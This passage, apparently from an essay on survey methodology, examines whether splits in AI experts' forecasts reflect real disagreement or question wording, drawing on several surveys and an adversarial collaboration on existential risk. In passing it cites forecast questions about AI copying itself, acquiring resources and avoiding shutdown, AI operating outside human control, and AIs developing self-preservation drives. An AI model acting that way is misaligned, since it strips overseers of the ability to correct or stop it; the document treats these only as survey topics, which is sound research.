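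But age explains only about 7% of the variance in which side people were on, and even in the group aged 35 to 49, 39% were on the side of diffusion. The gap also doesn't show whether the experts disagreed about the future or interpreted the question differently. Older respondents may expect AI to spread as computers did, from a few large organisations to almost everyone. They may also be more likely to take "diffusion" to mean that many people use AI, and computers would be a natural example of that too. CFR asked respondents how familiar they were with AI's technical development, so it could check whether the gap disappears among equally familiar respondents.

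### Questions with more than two answers

Later in the survey, CFR asked about the same future again, with several possible answers. Respondents picked the most likely frontier AI landscape for 2035: a US–China duopoly far ahead of everyone else, a duopoly with several near-peer competitors, "genuine multipolarity" with at least five actors at or near the frontier, or dominance by either country alone. Brandt and Segal don't discuss the results in either article, although these could help explain why few answers fell in the middle of the slider. If many respondents chose a duopoly with near-peers, the two peaks would exaggerate how far apart the experts are. The comparison would be rough, since "5+ actors" covers both five and fifty, and American dominance could mean one company or ten.

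The compulsory question about how poorer countries might develop did force respondents to choose the single most likely mechanism, "even if you think multiple factors will play a role". Brandt and Segal report that 64% think poorer countries would need a fundamental shift in how AI is built, away from models that require enormous amounts of data, energy and computing power. Of the four answers, the closest to this claim was that AI becomes "accessible at low cost". An expert could have chosen it because she expects the big companies to cut their prices without changing how they build AI.

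The Institute for Security and Technology, another American think tank, ran a survey in the same months that is easier to interpret. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 national security practitioners. The survey included options such as "unsure" and asked respondents to forecast AI timelines as three percentiles, which showed each person's uncertainty. When asked whether operators could detect a misbehaving AI agent, intervene and restore safe behaviour, 48% answered that it depends entirely on implementation. A slider from "easy" to "impossible" would have forced those people to choose a position, and a cut at the midpoint would have put most of them on one side or the other.

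The practitioners also gave a probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, but a quarter of them said 15% or less and another quarter said 75% or more. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the answers as clustered at both extremes. Experts can therefore disagree widely even without a bipolar slider, so CFR's respondents may disagree widely too. These three figures alone imply that disagreement between the practitioners makes up at least a fifth of the total variance, assuming they all understood "outside human control" in the same way. Nobody can calculate a similar minimum for CFR's respondents without first deciding what their scores measure.

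## How to tell disagreement from an effect of the question

Experts' choices alone can't show whether a split comes from two groups with firm opposing views or from experts who barely lean either way, so an analyst needs other evidence. The table lists five signs of real disagreement and what an analyst should see instead if the question itself produced the split.

| Mark | If the experts really disagree | If the question produced the split |
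|---|---|---|
| Both wordings | Those who agree with a statement disagree with its complement | Many agree with whichever statement they see |
| Probabilities | Far apart, with few near 50% | Mostly near 50% |
| Retest and opt-out | Most make the same pick weeks later, and few opt out | Many switch sides, and many opt out |
| Reasons | Experts cite conflicting facts or causes | Experts give similar reasons, or define the terms differently |
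| Near-term events | The two sides expect different things in the next few years | The two sides expect the same things |

Asking a panel the same question again gives a rough estimate of how many picks were arbitrary. Someone who picks at random has an even chance of switching the second time, so if 20% of the panel switch, about 40% were probably picking at random. News can also change minds, but it tends to move people in one direction, whereas random picks change in both directions about equally. The retest should also reverse the wording or the order, so that a preference for the more moderate-sounding statement isn't mistaken for a firm belief.

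Experts who interpret a question differently can show most of these signs of disagreement without disagreeing about the future. When LEAP panelists read the question about AI in schools in opposite ways, their answers could have been far apart, confident and consistent on a retest. The best way to detect this is to read the reasons they wrote. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the speakers' differences into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. A survey designer can remove differences over definitions by clarifying the wording. Differences over facts or causes are real disagreements about the forecast. People who differ only on moral premises may want different policies but give the same probability.

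Some LEAP panelists gave reasons that clearly conflict, drawing opposite conclusions from the same period. Murphy and colleagues quote one expert who thought that progress in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release didn't justify expecting rapid progress in the next five years. Another called the progress of the last three years immense and thought that highly autonomous systems could follow.

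### How much of the variation is disagreement

LEAP's finding that 49% of the variation lay within experts and 51% between them comes from questions about quantities, such as the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. For each such question, experts gave three numbers, which they thought the result had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below.

Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's three numbers, using a beta distribution for quantities with both a lower and an upper limit, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with only one limit. The within-person part is the average of the curves' variances, and the between-person part is the variance of the curves' means.

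Disagreement between experts made up 35% of the variation in forecasts of work hours for 2025 and 47% for 2030, and the rest lay within experts. For the share of new drug sales that will come from drugs discovered with AI, disagreement made up 59% of the variation for 2030 and 52% for 2040.

The main assumption concerns the tails. The three numbers don't show how likely an expert thinks very low or very high results are, but those probabilities have a large effect on the variance. If a Laplace distribution and a normal distribution both pass through the same three numbers, the Laplace has fatter tails and nearly twice the variance. If every expert's true variance were larger than the fitted variance by that ratio, the within-person share would rise from 49% to about 65%.

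The unfitted answers suggest that the result is roughly right. For work hours in 2030, the middle half of the experts' central forecasts ran from 9% to 30%, and the median expert's lower and upper forecasts were 9% and 28%. The typical expert's uncertainty was therefore about as large as the disagreement among experts.

A panel can split 50–50 on a forced choice without consisting of two camps. Suppose the experts' central forecasts form a bell curve, and each expert's own uncertainty is a bell curve of the same width. If a survey asked for the probability that the result will be above the panel's median forecast, the answers would be spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A forced choice would split the panel evenly, even though a fifth of the experts would have probabilities between 40% and 60%. Disagreement would account for only a third of the variance in the yes-or-no outcome, compared with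 half of the variance in the quantity being forecast.

The calculation also counts misunderstandings as disagreement. If two experts have different ideas of what it means for AI to "assist" an hour of work, the gap between their forecasts increases the between-person share.

### Sceptics and concerned experts work together

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. They discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The participants read background material,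 debated online and had moderated video calls every two weeks with someone from the other group.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Median chance of catastrophe, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median chance of catastrophe, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range, after | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned and sceptical groups hardly converged, and their ranges of forecasts still didn't overlap after eight weeks. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in a peer-reviewed journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

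Forecasts that people still hold after eight weeks of criticism are unlikely to come from careless reading or a slight preference for one wording. But the researchers deliberately chose participants who disagreed, so the study can't show how common such disagreement is among AI experts. Small changes of mind are also common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars reflecting on their own collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

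A forced choice would have hidden most of this disagreement. At the end, at least six of the 11 concerned participants put the chance of catastrophe at 20% or less. Under the threshold model, they would have joined all 11 sceptics in picking "AI will not cause an existential catastrophe by 2100". At least 17 of the 22 participants would have given the same answer, although the two groups' medians differed by a factor of more than 160.

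The variance formula also makes this disagreement look small. It measures gaps in percentage points, so the difference between the groups' average forecasts accounts for only about 13% of the total variance. For rare events, an analyst should also look at the ratio of the probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues measured changes of belief on a logarithmic scale because they considered a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

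### How well each side understood the other

At the end of the project, the participants listed what they considered the three best arguments for each side. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The concerned participants named the same three points for the sceptics' case. The sceptics also knew the main arguments for concern, including the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and the commercial pressure to neglect safety.

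The sceptics' summaries left out one concerned participant's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The concerned participants didn't mention the sceptics' point that there is little evidence that AI would want to harm large numbers of people. The researchers also judged how well the lists matched without asking participants whether the other side had understood them, and some participants said that it hadn't. The results are still good evidence that ignorance of the other side's arguments wasn't the main cause of the gap.

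The choice of question strongly affected how divided the 22 participants seemed. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. For severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the medians were 30% and 40%. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

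### Why near-term events explained so little

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for events, most of them by 2030, that might change people's minds. They turned the best into forecasting questions. Everyone estimated the chance that each event would happen, and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it did. The table shows the groups' median forecasts of how likely some of these events were.

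| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% |
| The government requires testing of AI models before release | 10% | 80% |
| AI alone writes published review articles and top-ten apps | 5% | 20% |
| US economic growth averages over 4% | 10% | 25% |
| AI risk becomes more politicised | 20% | 20% |

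The groups expected different things in the near term, which is a sign of real disagreement. But learning what happened would do little to reduce their disagreement about existential risk. Learning the answer to the METR question, one of the best they found, would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%. Learning the outcomes for near-term growth and AI-written articles would have hardly changed the median participant's forecast in either group.

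A single question is unlikely to raise a sceptic's probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to nearly 20%, partly because a consistent forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. If she now gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance, she can see at most a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or more, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

The participants may also have imagined different versions of the same event. If told that an AI will resist shutdown, a sceptic might imagine a harmless case that only technically meets the definition, while a concerned participant might imagine an AI defying a government. The concerned group also considered questions about AI safety research more important, while the sceptics put more importance on questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

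In a later pilot with the institute, METR found a near-term result that would explain much more of the disagreement, at least on one question. Eight experts in forecasting AI gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029, compared with 8% among ten superforecasters. If AI first outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%.

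Participants in the same pilot also forecast extreme effects on society, such as the world's energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was over 18% for every such outcome, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed that AI progress became ten times as fast. Some of it may come from different interpretations, since the experts generally took the faster progress to imply AGI, while the superforecasters disagreed about whether it did. The pilot had only 18 participants, so these medians could change a lot in a larger survey.

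Nobody can yet settle the long-range dispute by checking who has been more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters' and subject experts' 2022 forecasts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### What two opposed camps agree on

In April 2025, two widely read publications made very different forecasts. *AI 2027* describes AI automating AI research and soon becoming superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Later that year, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of *AI as Normal Technology* wrote a joint essay with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had brought them together.

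Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists 11 points of agreement. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop where some of its writers looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Both camps think that "strong AGI", which could do virtually everything humans can do but faster and cheaper, will probably not arrive before 2029. They also agree that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human values, that AI shouldn't control critical systems now, and that independent auditors should evaluate the most advanced models.

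Some forced choices would have separated the camps and hidden this agreement.

| Forced choice | What both camps accept |
|---|---|
| "AI is a normal technology" or "AI is not a normal technology" | It is normal before strong AGI, but wouldn't be if strong AGI arrived within a decade |
| "AI will match experts on today's benchmarks by 2028" or "AI will still fail at simple errands in 2029" | Both could happen |
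| "AI will transform the world" or "People exaggerate AI's importance" | AI will be at least as important as the internet |

Only the first of these pairs has statements that can't both be true or both be false, and it leaves out the condition that both camps' answers depend on. The statements about benchmarks and errands can both be true, though they sound like opposites. An AI that scores well on tests may still make mistakes when booking a flight on an ordinary website.

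The date in the question could also create or remove a split between experts whose beliefs stay the same. The three *AI 2027* writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it any time soon. If all five had to choose between "Strong AGI will arrive by the end of 2028" and "It will not", they would all pick "It will not". If the date were 2032, one of them would pick the first statement, and if it were 2035, three would.

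Wording can create agreement too. Several of the essay's points are only that something is "possible" or wouldn't be very surprising, and people who assign it very different probabilities can accept that. The writers also disagree about how much benchmark results reveal about real work. Their failed search for near-term disagreements is stronger evidence of agreement, because they were trying to find disagreement.

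Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. *AI 2027* forecasts that strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within a decade. The two sides disagree about the long run, even though their predictions for the next few years largely overlap. Similar near-term predictions are therefore not enough to show that a split in survey answers is an artefact of the question.

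### When the same experts rate near-opposites

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, comes closer to testing a mirrored pair. He asked 111 AI experts, mostly academics, to rate nine statements on a five-point scale. 37% agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives", and 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. These statements can't both be true, but both could be false, since an AI could have goals without trying to preserve itself.

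The average ratings suggest that some people agreed too readily. On a scale where three is neutral, the statement about tools without goals averaged 3.06 and the one about self-preservation averaged 3.39. If two statements are exact opposites, consistent ratings add up to six. If they can both be false but not both true, some experts will reject both, so the total should be six or less. Here it was 6.45. Industry respondents leaned towards agreeing with both statements, with averages of 3.50 and 3.36, although there were only about 18 of them.

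Two other statements show how a forced choice could make experts seem more divided than they are. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks. If everyone rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. That is a reasonable position, because a risk can be smaller than people claim and still deserve attention. A survey that made experts choose between the statements would have counted each of these people on only one side.

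Field also found evidence of real differences. Experts who expected AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that people can always turn off misbehaving AIs and that claims about catastrophic risk are exaggerated. In a separate group of beliefs, expecting AIs to have self-preservation drives went with concern about catastrophe. Random answers wouldn't produce this pattern, and a general tendency to agree would have linked all the statements instead of forming two groups. The survey couldn't measure how much the wording contributed, because everyone rated the same statements and nobody had to choose between them.

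### The missing experiment

A survey organiser could measure these effects by randomly assigning AI experts to five groups. The first group agrees or disagrees with statement A, the second does the same with its complement, and the third must pick one of the two. The fourth gets the same choice but can opt out, and the fifth gives a probability for A. The organiser randomises the order of the statements when both appear, and asks everyone for a short reason for their answer and a few near-term forecasts. After about six weeks, all the groups answer again, but those who saw only one statement now see the other.

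The table shows possible results from two invented panels. In the first, 52% of experts firmly expect A, 44% firmly expect its complement and 4% have no view. In the second, 18% expect A, 12% expect its complement and 70% have no view.

| Group | Firm panel | Unsure panel |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 55% agree | 62% agree |
| Complement alone | 47% agree | 53% agree |
| Forced pair | 54% pick A | 54% pick A |
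| Pair with opt-out | 52% A, 44% complement, 4% opt out | 18% A, 12% complement, 70% opt out |
| Probability | Most answers near 5% or 95% | Most answers near 50% |
| Retest of the forced pair | 98% make the same pick | 65% make the same pick |

The forced pair gives the same result for both panels, but the results from every other group help to tell them apart. Agreement with the two single statements adds up to 102% in the firm panel and 115% in the unsure panel. Real results would probably fall between these extremes.

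The number of experts needed depends on the smallest effect the organiser wants to detect. To compare the shares p₁ and p₂ in two groups, the usual formula for the size of each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For shares of 55% and 45%, each group needs 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390 experts. Five groups would need about 1,950 experts. Detecting a shift of five points instead of ten would take about four times as many.

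Even 390 people per group may not be enough. If the organiser makes four comparisons and wants to keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%, each group needs about 550 people. Some participants will also drop out before the retest. LEAP lost 23% of its expert responses between the first two surveys, and at that rate a group needs about 510 people at the start to have 390 at the end.

AI Impacts had 2,778 respondents in 2023, enough for five groups of about 555. LEAP's 339 experts would form five groups of about 68, too few to reliably detect shifts smaller than about 24 points. Most other expert surveys are smaller than LEAP. Field received replies from about 10% of the people he invited. At that rate, an organiser would have to invite almost 20,000 experts to get 1,950 answers.

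### Designs for small groups of experts

With a small panel, the organiser can ask the same people in two formats, several weeks apart. Half get the forced pair first and the probability later, and the other half get the reverse, so that the effect of news between the surveys isn't mistaken for an effect of the format. A probability above 50% counts as a pick for A.

Asking the same experts in both formats takes fewer people because each expert is compared with herself. Suppose 15% of experts move towards A when the format changes and 5% move away from it, a net shift of ten points. Detecting this with 80% power would take about 155 people, compared with 780 split between two separate groups. If 20% moved towards A and 10% away, it would take about 235. LEAP's panel is large enough for either case.

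People may fit their second answer to their first, as can happen when one person rates both statements of a pair. This would make the effect of the format look smaller than it is. A longer gap between rounds helps, but it also leaves more time for news to change people's minds. As a check, the organiser can use the first round alone, since nobody has an earlier answer to remember.

An organiser with only 100 experts could ask each of them the same 20 questions, four in each of the five formats, and vary which questions get which format from person to person. This produces 2,000 answers, or 400 per format, without asking anyone the same question twice. The organiser could then tell whether forced choices generally give different results from probabilities, but couldn't reliably tell how the format affected answers to any single question, because only 20 experts would have answered it in each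 format.
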